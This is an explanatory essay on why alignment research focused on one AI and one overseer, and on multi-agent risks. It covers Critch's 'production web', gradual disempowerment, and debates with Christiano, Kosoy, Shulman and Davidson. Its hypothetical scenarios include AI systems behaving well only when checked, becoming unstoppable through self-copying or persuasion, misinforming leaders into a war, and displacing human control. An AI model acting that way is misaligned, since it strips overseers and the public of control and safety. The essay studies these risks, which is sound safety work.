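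Researchers had long studied groups of AI systems in work that wasn't labeled as safety research. Critch and Krueger's bibliography includes papers from 2016 to 2018 on agents that learn to communicate, compete and anticipate each other's learning. Their claim covers such papers only if someone cites them as relevant to catastrophic risk, so it is partly a claim about what people called safety research.

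### What a proper count would need

Later work has repeated the claim, but on similar evidence. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write that existing work has mainly focused on specifying and learning values, or on "a single agent or on humanity as a monolith". They cite other work in support, including Critch and Krueger, but do not count papers. The phrase "humanity as a monolith" is still useful because it describes research that covers everyone but treats them as having one set of goals. Such research belongs with the one-human work.

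The five agendas largely fit the picture of a single human overseer. Four don't directly address multiple stakeholders, and the fifth treats them mostly as a matter for law and policy. The picture of a single AI fits less closely. The usual aim was one well-behaved agent, but at least three of the agendas include research involving several AI systems, and debate and amplification also involve several.

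Replacing "much" and "primarily" with a percentage would first require choosing a set of papers and deciding whether to include research on groups of AI systems that never mentions safety. It would also require rules for counting people. The 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences, for instance, used data from many people but treated them as one person in the mathematics. Rules for counting AI systems would have to cover copies, and helpers that exist only during training. Many papers, such as those on methods for seeing inside a neural network, may assume nothing about the number of people or systems. These would need a separate category, because counting them as single/single would inflate that total. Two or more readers should sort the papers independently and report how often they disagree.

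These choices could easily change the result. At least three of the five agendas depart from the one-AI picture if one research idea involving several AI systems is enough, but none does if interaction between AI systems has to be the main subject.

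## Why study one AI and one overseer first?

Researchers have good reasons to concentrate on one AI system and one overseer. Some of the best come from Critch and Krueger, who wanted more work on the other three cases but never suggested that the first was solved or unimportant.

### A prerequisite for the other cases

Critch and Krueger describe aligning one AI system with one person as the first and simplest prerequisite for safely bringing highly intelligent AI systems into society. They think arrangements with more people and systems are very unlikely to turn out well if nobody can get one system to do what one person wants. They also say that even this simple case was still a hard problem in many domains in 2020.

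At Mara's bakery, for example, a rule for sharing cash between her three assistants is useless if the payments assistant ignores it. Similarly, if Ben and Chloe want an assistant to help them draw up a contract within Mara's written limits, the assistant has to understand what Ben wants, what Chloe wants and what Mara's limits mean. It therefore faces three one-person problems before any bargaining begins.

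Hardly anyone disputes this much, but it is a weaker reason to study one AI and one overseer first than it seems. People need a prerequisite before they use what depends on it, but they can research both at once, just as an architect can design a roof while builders pour the foundations.

Critch developed his side of the argument in two essays, published in November 2020 and March 2021. In the first, he compares the "stepping stone" defence of alignment research to a defence that alignment researchers had themselves rejected. Most AI researchers worked on making systems more capable, and saw this as a step towards safe and useful applications. Alignment researchers complained that these capabilities researchers weren't looking far enough ahead. Critch thought alignment researchers were now making the same mistake, one step further on.

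### How progress on the first case can do harm

Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. New knowledge about single/single delegation will probably help people who study the later cases, but products that use this knowledge can make the later cases more dangerous. This happens in five steps:

1. Researchers make a major breakthrough in single/single delegation, while multi/multi delegation remains poorly understood.
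2. Developers use the breakthrough to release several AI systems, each meant to serve a different stakeholder.
3. The systems meet in the world, which creates a multi/multi situation immediately.
4. Nobody designed the systems with an accurate picture of how they would affect each other, so errors are likely.
5. If the systems are powerful enough as a group, some of those errors threaten people's safety.

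This sequence doesn't require anyone to be reckless. A company that perfected Mara's payments assistant would naturally sell it to the other bakeries, and the race to pay the mill early would begin with the second or third sale. Society usually learns from premature releases by living through them, but Critch and Krueger worry that nobody can learn from an error that causes extinction.

They list three other ways in which success with one AI and one overseer could backfire. Rival developers who trust their ability to direct powerful systems may become more willing to release them, which would speed up a race. Consumers may hand over so many tasks that their own abilities atrophy. And a method that works on weak systems may give people false confidence about strong ones. For example, "just turn it off" is good advice for most machines, but it would be politically impossible to follow if the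 machine ran a country's food distribution.

The harm from premature release depends partly on how companies decide when a product is ready. Critch argued about this in 2020 with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons. Critch thinks companies release a system once it is reliable enough, and other considerations hardly matter. On this view, better alignment research leads companies to release products earlier, but with about the same reliability. Christiano thinks companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, and release a system when its overall quality is high enough.

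To see the difference, suppose a system starts at zero on both qualities and gains one point a year on each. The company releases it after five years under both Critch's rule, with a threshold of 5 for reliability, and Christiano's, with a threshold of 10 for the two qualities together. Now suppose alignment research doubles the yearly gain in reliability.

| Release rule | Time to release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
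|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 5 | 2.5 years | 5 | 2.5 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 10 | 3.3 years | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The product comes out sooner under both rules, so society has less time to prepare for many such products interacting, but under Christiano's rule the product is also more reliable. Christiano and Critch didn't settle which rule better describes how companies decide, and Critch noted that confidentiality agreements cover much of the information about those decisions.

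Critch later added that he expects companies to wait until a system is reliable enough to serve its owner's competitive interests. That level of reliability could be well below what a safe economy full of such systems would require.

### Can human institutions handle the rest?

Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which technical researchers may be able to stop after the case of one AI and one overseer, because people already know how to live with others who have different aims, through laws, treaties, markets and standards bodies. If this view is right, there is no pressing need to work out multi/multi delegation before AI systems become powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, since governments and companies could agree either not to build such systems or to keep them safe.

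Besides the Montreal Protocol, its supporters can cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community of engineers with no formal hierarchy that created and still governs the protocols computers use to exchange data across the internet. Its members adopt a standard when most of them are satisfied and somebody has shown that it works, a principle they call "rough consensus and running code."

Supporters of the pessimistic view can point to the 2010 flash crash. Critch and Krueger think such surprises could be much worse if AI lets algorithms interact across a much wider range of activities. Their other example is the First World War, in which an unprecedented number of soldiers died because commanders' tactics hadn't caught up with their weapons. Armies had machine guns and mustard gas, which came out of the previous century's technology.

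Critch and Krueger also consider what might happen if, ten years from now, half of all people could think a thousand times faster than they do today. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly. But if the fastest-growing industries were also the most polluting, they could ruin the environment before anyone responded. The upheaval could also tempt many groups to seize power at once. Powerful AI assistants might destabilise society in a similar way, even if each worked well for its own user.

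The four historical cases suggest what to look for, though they can't establish which view is right. They differ in speed. Governments had years to respond to the damage to the ozone layer, while the flash crash was over before any committee could have met. They also differ in whether each party gains by not cooperating. An engineer who ignores the internet's standards mostly cuts himself off from everyone else, but the baker who pays the mill early gains by getting flour. Institutions should therefore find it easiest to manage AI systems where events are slow and everyone benefits from a common rule.

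Critch thinks institutions need help from technical research, because governments hesitate to demand something that companies can plausibly call impossible. A company can easily dismiss a demand for algorithms that are ten years of research away, but not for algorithms that researchers have already published. One reader, who had worked for a medical equipment company, disagreed. Makers of medical equipment, including equipment that contains AI, must document every step of development, and a regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market. The reader argued that governments could apply the same rules to developers of powerful AI without any new technology.

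The reader's example works well for oversight of a single company. But an auditor who reads one company's records won't necessarily learn how its product will behave among its rivals' products. Technical work on multi/multi delegation would help with that.

Critch and Krueger remark that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcomes they expect. They recommend working on multi/multi delegation in advance, which they call *multi/multi preparedness*, and present this as a value judgement, not a forecast. This precautionary view is easy to accept because it requires so little. It is a good reason not to postpone the work, but a funder can't use it to decide whether to spend 5% or 50% of the budget on that work.

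### Easier to define and to test

Researchers need to know what would count as success, and with one AI and one overseer this is at least roughly clear. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he had seen satisfactory mathematical definitions of an AI system that intends to help its user. He had no such definition for many people and many systems, and said "multi-multi alignment" almost doesn't make sense as a concept. He also thinks it is mathematically harder to make a decentralised group of systems obey a constraint than to make one system obey it.

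Critch responds by asking only whether AI technology has caused human extinction, which people can agree on even when they disagree about alignment. This clearly defines failure in the multi/multi case, but nobody can test for it by experiment. Researchers therefore need to study smaller failures that are easy enough to define, such as traffic jams among self-driving cars or Mara's overdraft.

The claim about testing is also weaker than it looks, because a test of one system is little evidence about a million uses of it. Critch's November 2020 essay considers an operation, such as deploying a system or letting it make a decision, that will happen a million times and would be disastrous if it failed even once. To be just 55% sure of avoiding any failure, people must be about 99.99994% sure of each operation, because 0.9999994 to the power of one million is about 0.55.

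Laboratory tests don't come close to this. If a developer tries an operation 1,000 times without a failure, they can be 95% confident, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A rate just under that would still produce nearly 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the operations are independent, which could easily be false for competing AI systems, since one trading program's mistake, for instance, can set off another's.

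A student can reasonably begin with the single/single case, where she can tell whether she has made progress. But it would be a mistake for a whole field to stay there for that reason, since important problems may lie in the other cases.

### Where one more researcher does most good

The arguments so far concern whole fields. In 2021 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the subject, considered where one more researcher would help most. He thought the catastrophes Critch described would require failures of both alignment and coordination, so fixing either could prevent them. His best guess was that an additional technical researcher would do more good by working on getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He held this view loosely and thought a person's own interest in one topic or the other mattered more, and Critch emphatically agreed that interest mattered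 more.

Critch objects that companies will pay for single/single alignment anyway. He told the Future of Life Institute that the world economy is set up to sell to individual customers and companies, and that an AI product that doesn't do what the customer wants won't sell. He counts the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict which films a user would like, as an alignment problem. Nobody in particular makes money by getting AI systems from several companies and countries to cooperate, so he expects that work to remain neglected. He recommends working on delegation with many stakeholders to anyone who has no preference between that and transparency (understanding what goes on inside AI systems).

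He put rough numbers on this in the November 2020 essay, scoring research areas out of ten, though he calls the scores entirely subjective. Learning a user's preferences gets 1 for how much further contributions would help existential safety, and its neglect score falls from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020. Computational social choice, which studies algorithms for combining many people's preferences, gets 7 for helpfulness and 5 for neglect in 2020. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI systems learn by interacting, gets only 2 for helpfulness, so he doesn't simply favour areas with more agents. He thinks its most likely use is to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines.

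Christiano accepts that companies want AI systems that do what they are told, but they may not be able to build them. If large companies try hard and still fail, more alignment researchers could be what they lack. Critch says he would start recommending alignment work to new researchers if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. He also says he isn't asking existing alignment researchers to leave. His advice is for the next person who would otherwise have gone into making AI more capable.

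A simple calculation helps locate the disagreement. Assume that one more researcher's contribution is proportional to the size of the risk and inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment failure carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and has 1,000 researchers, while coordination failure carries a 5% risk and has 100. The new researcher then does five times as much good on coordination (5/100 against 10/1,000). But this assumes that research reduces both risks equally well. If a year of technical work on coordination achieves only a tenth as much as a year of work on alignment, the new researcher does twice as much good on alignment.

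Christiano doubts that most of the kinds of research Critch recommends would help much, so he would use a low figure for that last quantity. Shah agrees that companies have strong incentives to solve alignment, and partly for that reason puts the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at about 10% if people worried about the long-term future do nothing extra. But he is much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance will cope with the remaining problems. A field's neglect therefore isn't enough reason for a new researcher to join it. Critch also needs to show that the risk is large and that the research would work, and he has less evidence for these claims than for the neglect.

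### When one system is enough

A more frightening reason to start with one AI system is that one might be enough to kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are most associated with this argument, hold that it is very hard to give a powerful system the right aim, and that a mistake could be fatal. If they are right, good relations among all the other systems might not save anyone.

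Critch and Krueger make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Humans can survive only within a narrow range of physical conditions, and most possible future states of the Earth fall outside it. A machine, by contrast, may function in air that people can't breathe. An unstoppable AI system that transformed the planet would therefore probably make it uninhabitable for humans unless people had worked hard to prevent this.

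In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch described three abilities that might each make a system unstoppable. It could run factories that build more factories and defend themselves. It could copy itself so fast that the copies, or their waste, covered the Earth. Or it could be persuasive enough to talk enough people out of any attempt to unite against it. None of these requires the system to be better than humans at everything.

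Critch thinks this kind of disaster is possible but not the most likely one. In 2021 he put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. He put the chance that two or more competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out at 10% or more. These are his personal estimates, and he gave no model to support them. Someone with the opposite estimates would have a strong reason to study the single system first.

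Even a catastrophe caused by one system can result from the work of several developers. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, Group A releases a powerful system that manages machine-learning projects online. It isn't dangerous, because it lacks one important mental ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm that happens to supply that ability. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes unstoppable. Neither group's work was catastrophic by itself, so neither group could have found the danger by testing only what it had built.

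This argument also gives a reason not to postpone work on the other cases. If a single misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, then every developer capable of building one has to use a good alignment method, including those who are in a hurry or think the danger is exaggerated. Getting them all to do so is a problem with many stakeholders, and it becomes more urgent the more seriously one takes the danger from a single system.

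### Causes that are not justifications

These arguments may explain why some researchers deliberately chose the one-to-one case. But researchers can also fall into a habit for reasons that nobody would use to defend it, and the evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Critch and Krueger suggest that researchers concentrated on single/single delegation because it is conceptually simpler and still difficult. This is an informed conjecture, which they qualify with "perhaps". The mathematics gives it some support, since the shortcut that makes the assistance game tractable would no longer work if the game included people with competing aims.

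*Training set-ups and benchmarks.* The standard reward model is documented as treating its raters as one person. Researchers who used the method every day may plausibly have come to think in terms of one overseer, but this is conjecture. Benchmarks may have had a similar effect, which is also conjecture. A test that marks one system's answers against one key rewards progress on one system, and researchers who want publishable results tend to work on what the test measures. Habit may also be part of why *AssistanceZero*, in 2025, still had one human and one assistant. Using a simple model is different from arguing that it should come first, and the explicit arguments described above date from 2020 and 2021.

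Commercial demand may be part of the reason. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that alignment had received little attention in universities until AI became profitable, and that it was now taking off because companies needed products that did what customers wanted. This is an insider's testimony, not a measurement. Commercial demand also can't explain every case, since Soares and Fallenstein asked about one agent in the agenda they wrote in 2014 for a non-profit institute with nothing to sell.

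There may also be no demand for research on problems that nobody is responsible for. Critch compares them to a medical appointment that ends in an unexpected bill. The person who booked the visit, the specialist who should have checked the insurance, the insurer, the doctor and the patient could each have prevented it. They all wanted the patient to get treatment, but none of them was clearly responsible for making sure the visit was covered. He expects the public to blame a company when its own AI system does harm, which gives the company a reason to pay for research. When three companies' systems cause harm by interacting, each company can blame the other two.

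Division of labour is the best-documented cause, because researchers stated it themselves. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve. Russell and colleagues put conflicts between people under law and ethics. In the 2020 exchange with Critch, Christiano said that improving the institutions that will have to cope with AI was among the most important things anyone could do, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. Economists and political scientists had spent decades on bargaining, voting and treaties, so it was sensible for any one researcher to leave these subjects to them. The risk is that economists may not know how AI systems will behave, while the people who build those systems assume that somebody else is studying what happens when the systems interact.

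Critch and Krueger also mention that computer scientists did not customarily write about the harm their work might do. That probably held back research on catastrophic risk in general, but it doesn't explain why the existing research favoured one AI and one overseer.

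## If each AI served its own overseer well, would the outcome be safe?

In March 2021 Critch argued that AI technology could wipe out humanity even if researchers solved the single/single case, so that every company and government had an AI system that tried to do what its overseer wanted. In his scenarios, no single person, company or machine would be the main cause. His essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, drew long replies from Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and others, who thought the disasters he described could happen only if the AI systems served their overseers badly.

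### The production web

Critch's main example is a fictional story about companies:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a business's cash flow and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their jobs. Companies that automate their management pull ahead, so the others follow, and some replace even their chief executives.
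3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. With robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, machines have replaced most of its human workers, who retire on generous terms.
4. Goods become very cheap. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail. Courts can't easily find any harm, because competition law looks at whether consumers are better off.
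5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone is sure, the factories are too well defended, and people depend on them too much, for anyone to shut them down.
6. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same in every version. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with loose regulations boom until stricter countries relax theirs.

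He calls a pattern of this kind a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it tends to continue when one part is disturbed, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter which people, companies or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

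In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If one company slows down to protect people, it loses business to a faster one, which takes over its role. Aligning or shutting down a single company's AI might therefore achieve little. Critch suggests making sure that all the AI systems and companies strongly prefer not to push humans aside, and reducing the competitive pressure itself. He thinks both may be necessary. He adds that some of these processes are good, such as a proposed market in which firms would compete to supply regulation for AI.

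The different versions of the story make Critch's claim clearer, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because he wrote all the endings. His critics doubt that a real economy full of loyal AI systems would keep heading towards the same result.

### Two loyal AIs and a bad result

A simple game shows how loyal AI systems can produce an outcome that none of their owners wants. Two firms, A and B, each have an AI chief executive that cares only about its own firm's owner. Each AI must choose to restrain its firm's growth or expand as fast as possible. The first number in each cell is what A's owner gets, and the second is what B's owner gets.

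| | B restrains | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A expands | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A's owner gets 4 from expanding and 3 from restraint. If B expands, A's owner gets 1 from expanding and 0 from restraint. A's AI therefore expands whatever it expects B to do, and B's AI reasons the same way. Each owner ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Neither AI has misunderstood its owner, and consulting the owners more often wouldn't help, because each would approve of its AI's decision given what the other firm is doing. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

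Suppose the AIs can sign a contract that takes effect only if both sign, and that fines a firm 2 if it expands. If the other firm restrains, expanding is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from restraining. If the other firm expands, expanding is worth 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 from restraining. Both AIs therefore restrain. Each also has good reason to sign, because its owner gets 3 instead of 1 if the other AI signs, and 1 either way if it doesn't. Neither AI has to care about the other's owner, but somebody must be able to detect expansion and collect the fine.

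But the game is a poor model of extinction, because both owners still get 1 when both firms expand. If that outcome were worth −100 to each owner, an AI that expected its rival to expand would do better to restrain, because its owner would get 0 instead of −100. So two loyal AIs that understood the stakes would not both knowingly choose that outcome.

The dilemma can return when many firms each cause only a small part of the harm. Suppose expansion earns a firm's owner 1, but if every firm expands, the combined damage costs each owner 10. With five firms, each firm's expansion costs its own owner 2, so a loyal AI doesn't expand, even without an agreement. With 1,000 firms, each firm's expansion costs its own owner only 0.01, so every loyal AI expands, and every owner ends up 9 worse off than if none had expanded.

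### Which decision does a loyal chief executive get wrong?

In Critch's story, the shareholders lose everything, including their lives, because of companies they own. Christiano objected by asking which decision an AI chief executive aligned with those shareholders would get wrong.

An aligned company could automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other, and it would use the proceeds as its shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to get electricity for its factories. If board members could no longer tell whether the company was serving them, an aligned chief executive would explain the situation and ask for their help.

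Some of the story's details support Christiano. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks that their makers tuned to produce good business results. The companies' AI systems are not aligned with the people who own and use them, which is an ordinary single/single problem, as Kosoy also pointed out.

Critch answered that competition would lead boards to weaken their own control. In this scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival companies have already stopped holding such meetings. Every board wishes the others would stop letting their AIs act without meetings, but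 the boards don't reach an agreement. Critch mentioned competition law, which restricts deals between rivals, as one obstacle.

Christiano replied that this AI was plainly misaligned. If it behaves well only when someone can check, and it understands that its actions will lead to its owners' deaths, it is a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. An AI that was really trying to help its board wouldn't turn against it because the board had missed a few meetings.

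Christiano's argument is stronger. Skipped meetings explain why a company might make more decisions that its board regrets, but not why a capable and loyal AI would let those decisions lead to the death of everyone on the board.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that companies usually aim to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same as benefiting their shareholders. A company could raise its share price while poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by destroying a competitor whose shares she also owns. An AI could therefore serve the company's official aim perfectly and still harm the company's shareholders. Whether the AI served its overseer well depends on whether the overseer is the company or its shareholders.

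### How much does it cost to care about people?

Even if every AI remained loyal, owners who spent nothing on human welfare might gradually grow richer than those who did. Christiano thinks this would happen very slowly. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income while one reinvests 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger, her share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, her share falls by only about 31%. In that case she would be nearly 6,900 times richer than at the start, so she could easily afford to keep people safe.

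Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run. But he expected that ignoring human values would give a larger advantage early on, while several powers were competing. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that cares mostly about efficient business, and with its AI systems it makes A more productive. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer restrain the group, so B allows a similar group to grow. The AI systems do what their owners want throughout, and the danger is that owners who care mostly about efficient business gain power.

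Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete people who care about human welfare but also invest for the future. Critch answered that the culture that cares about welfare would often find it easiest to invest in the power-seeking culture's methods or copy them. As Christiano pointed out, this assumes that those methods were already better at gaining influence, which is what he had asked Critch to explain.

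Critch also drew on a suggestion from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. He thought the production-focused parts of rival cultures might cooperate so well that they overwhelmed both cultures. Christiano replied that firms in the production web compete for profit, so they would have to bargain like anyone else. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors for free would lose ground to one that sold them. Critch thought two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained, but he didn't show why firms would find such deals easier to make than deals to protect people.

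### Could the AIs arrange their own cooperation?

Kosoy accepted that AI systems with different users might interact badly, and that an aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. But she thought solving the single/single case could do much to prevent bad interactions. A user with a loyal but uncooperative AI could ask it to design a cooperative one. The AI would also have a reason to make itself more cooperative if it thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same.

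The contract between firms A and B illustrates her argument. When signing costs nothing, the AI should sign if there is any chance that the other side will. If signing costs 0.1, perhaps because the firm must reveal trade secrets, the AI should sign when that chance is above 5%, since success gains its owner 2 and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Kosoy said only that the problem of cooperation might plausibly reduce to single/single alignment, and that finding out would take more research.

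Carl Shulman, a researcher who also joined the discussion, applied similar reasoning to governments. The leading powers already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with each other. Shulman expected them to act if their AI advisers honestly warned them that current policies would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. He thought few enough parties were involved for a bargain to be feasible, though this could change if AI allowed small companies or countries to match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. He also accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

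But an AI can be loyal to its overseer and still bargain badly. Critch's essay describes a "flash war", in which two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if its system detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the system gives them false information and the result is the same.

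Another participant changed the story so that the AI systems try to serve their governments but recommend dangerous threats because they are bad at this kind of strategy. Leaders trust the systems because they do well at other tasks. Shulman doubted that governments would hand irreversible decisions to such incompetent systems, and expected any AI capable enough for the job to forecast the danger. The other participant was less sure, since leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

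Kosoy's solution therefore works only if the AI systems become good at designing agreements before people let them make irreversible commitments. Their owners must also let them negotiate, and a board worried about losing a week to its rivals may refuse.

### Nearly aligned, a million times

Critch thought his critics were treating alignment as a yes-or-no property when it is a matter of degree. He warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because the difference becomes large over many decisions. A system that is always right will get a million independent decisions right, but the chance that a system that is right 99.99% of the time will do so is 0.9999 to the power of one million, or about 4 × 10^−44.

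Critch earlier used the same arithmetic to calculate that 99.99994% certainty about each operation gives 55% certainty over a million operations. This arithmetic applies directly only if failures are independent, but decisions by copies of one AI model may all fail for the same reason.

Suppose each of a million decisions has a 0.01% chance of causing disaster. If the failures are independent, disaster is almost certain. Now suppose that all the risk comes from one hidden flaw, which has a 0.01% chance of existing and would make every decision disastrous if it did. Then there is a 99.99% chance that nothing goes wrong. We can therefore infer very little about the overall risk from the reliability of each decision. But a shared flaw could be harder to recover from, because it would affect every system at once and might leave none working to repair the damage.

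The calculation also works without assuming independence. Each probability is then the chance that an operation is safe given that all the earlier ones were, and 99.99994% is the geometric mean of these chances. After many safe operations, people can reasonably become more confident about the next one. But Critch points out that a process that was safe 1,000 times in a controlled setting may not be safe a million times under changing conditions. AI systems that transform the economy will change the conditions under which they operate.

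The production web might cause catastrophic harm without any single fatal failure, since its companies use up resources gradually. When harm adds up this way, the average total is the same whether or not the individual harms are independent. If a million operations must cause less than 100 units of damage in total, each must cause less than 0.0001 units on average. Critch's figure of 0.00001 is ten times stricter than necessary.

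Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but objected that the AI systems in the story were far from aligned, because they knew they could do much better for their owners and didn't care. Critch's calculations also assume that nobody notices and corrects the errors. This is reasonable for a flash war, but much less so for a drinking water shortage that takes years to develop.

### Gradual disempowerment

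In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including David Krueger, introduced the term *gradual disempowerment* for a broader version of this worry. They argued that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI abilities improved without a sudden leap and no AI system openly seized power.

Their argument is that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because they depended on people to work, create and take part. That dependence disappears as machines become better at these roles. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour, for example, has less reason to look after them. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. People with less money have less political influence, and when people celebrate handing decisions to AI, companies and governments can do so more easily. The process is called *gradual* in contrast to a sudden takeover,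 but it might still take only a few years. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, describes it as a "Phase 2" problem, meaning one that remains after people have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse.

The researcher Tom Davidson disputed this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as very rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. Human wages may disappear, but some people will still own capital, and loyal AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition from new copies may drive those wages down, or governments can tax them. Most people could still lose their influence, but Davidson doesn't see why the owners and leaders at the top would lose theirs.

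He argues that only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power and could agree to prevent it. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the game between firms A and B, suppose each AI restrains until the other expands, then expands forever. Breaking the arrangement earns 4 once and then 1 per round, while keeping it earns 3 per round. Restraint is better if the chance of another round is above one third. But the AIs must be able to see what the other firm did, and the calculation fails if one round of expansion is enough to defeat the rival for good.

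Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This figure doesn't come from a model. He also wrote the strongest scenario he could for the opposing side, with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their systems for customers. In it, people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and adopt beliefs that justify the choice. Those who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, although its AI systems are no longer well aligned with their users' interests.

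Kulveit replied that his argument doesn't require AIs to be misaligned in the usual sense of failing to do what their developers want and approve. He expects the AI systems of governments and companies to serve the institutions rather than the people who formally lead them. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks that a president or chief executive is often more like a servant of the organisation than its master. A government's leaders may end up merely approving the decisions of its AI systems if those systems serve the state as a whole, but the country moves towards dictatorship if they serve the president personally.

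A critic of this comparison pointed out that English kings lost power through violence and the fear of it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he also defied Parliament. Later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. To the critic, this history looked more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence. But the critic accepted that persuasion also played a part, since aristocrats read arguments for giving the people more power.

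Kulveit's point about institutions shows a weakness in the idea of "one overseer". Critch and Krueger's taxonomy counts a united institution as one stakeholder, so an AI that serves a ministry perfectly is a single/single success, even if the ministry stops serving anyone inside or outside it.

Other defenders of the hypothesis doubted that owners would always choose safety. One of the paper's authors suggested that a leader might knowingly accept an eventual AI takeover in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power first. Another defender observed that a fully loyal AI could still offer to build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner who fears a rival might accept, even if the AI is honest about the risk. If owners did this ten times and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9^10, or about 35%.

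Loyal AI systems would remove the most direct route to their own overseers' extinction, as Christiano and Davidson argue. Such systems would do much less to protect people who don't own one, or whose leaders are willing to gamble.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to factual questions that nobody has yet answered:

- *How hard is it to check an AI's work?* If a small team can do it in a few days, an AI that skips the check has probably drifted only a little, and the main problem is that rivals won't wait. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, then alignment was never solved. One participant in the 2021 discussion suspected that Critch had the first situation in mind and Christiano the second.
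- *How much do companies gain by neglecting people?* Christiano's estimate assumes that welfare costs a few per cent of income. The conclusion could change if human approval slows every decision, because a company that takes a week over each deal may lose most of them.
- *How many parties have to agree?* Davidson and Shulman expect a small number of powerful governments and companies to be enough. An agreement between them would achieve less if thousands of smaller companies could build equally powerful systems, or if the large ones couldn't detect cheating.
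- *Who will have a loyal AI?* A comment quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. People might lose power because they never get AI systems that represent them, even when such systems are technically possible and cost nothing extra. Or they might lose it even if everybody has one. Only the second claim directly contradicts Christiano and Kosoy.
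- *Will AI systems become good negotiators and forecasters before people give them irreversible powers?* Kosoy's and Shulman's arguments need this to happen in time. Good performance at other tasks is weak evidence that it has.
- *Will AI progress continue while people lose influence?* *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If unemployment or political unrest interrupted that progress, people would have more time to notice what was happening and reverse it.

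## What changes when one person directs many AI systems?

Competition between owners caused most of the disasters discussed in the 2021 debate. If one person owns all the AI systems, there is no such competition and no dispute about whose wishes count. But the systems must still coordinate when each sees only part of a situation. Critch and Krueger point out that instructing N systems differs from instructing one system N times, because each system can do sensible work and still interfere with the others.

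They thought coordination could go wrong in two opposite ways, and there is now evidence of both. Systems that coordinate badly may waste money or other resources, as when Mara's assistants overdrew her account. If systems coordinate better than anyone expected, they may become powerful as a group, for example by bargaining collectively with a government.

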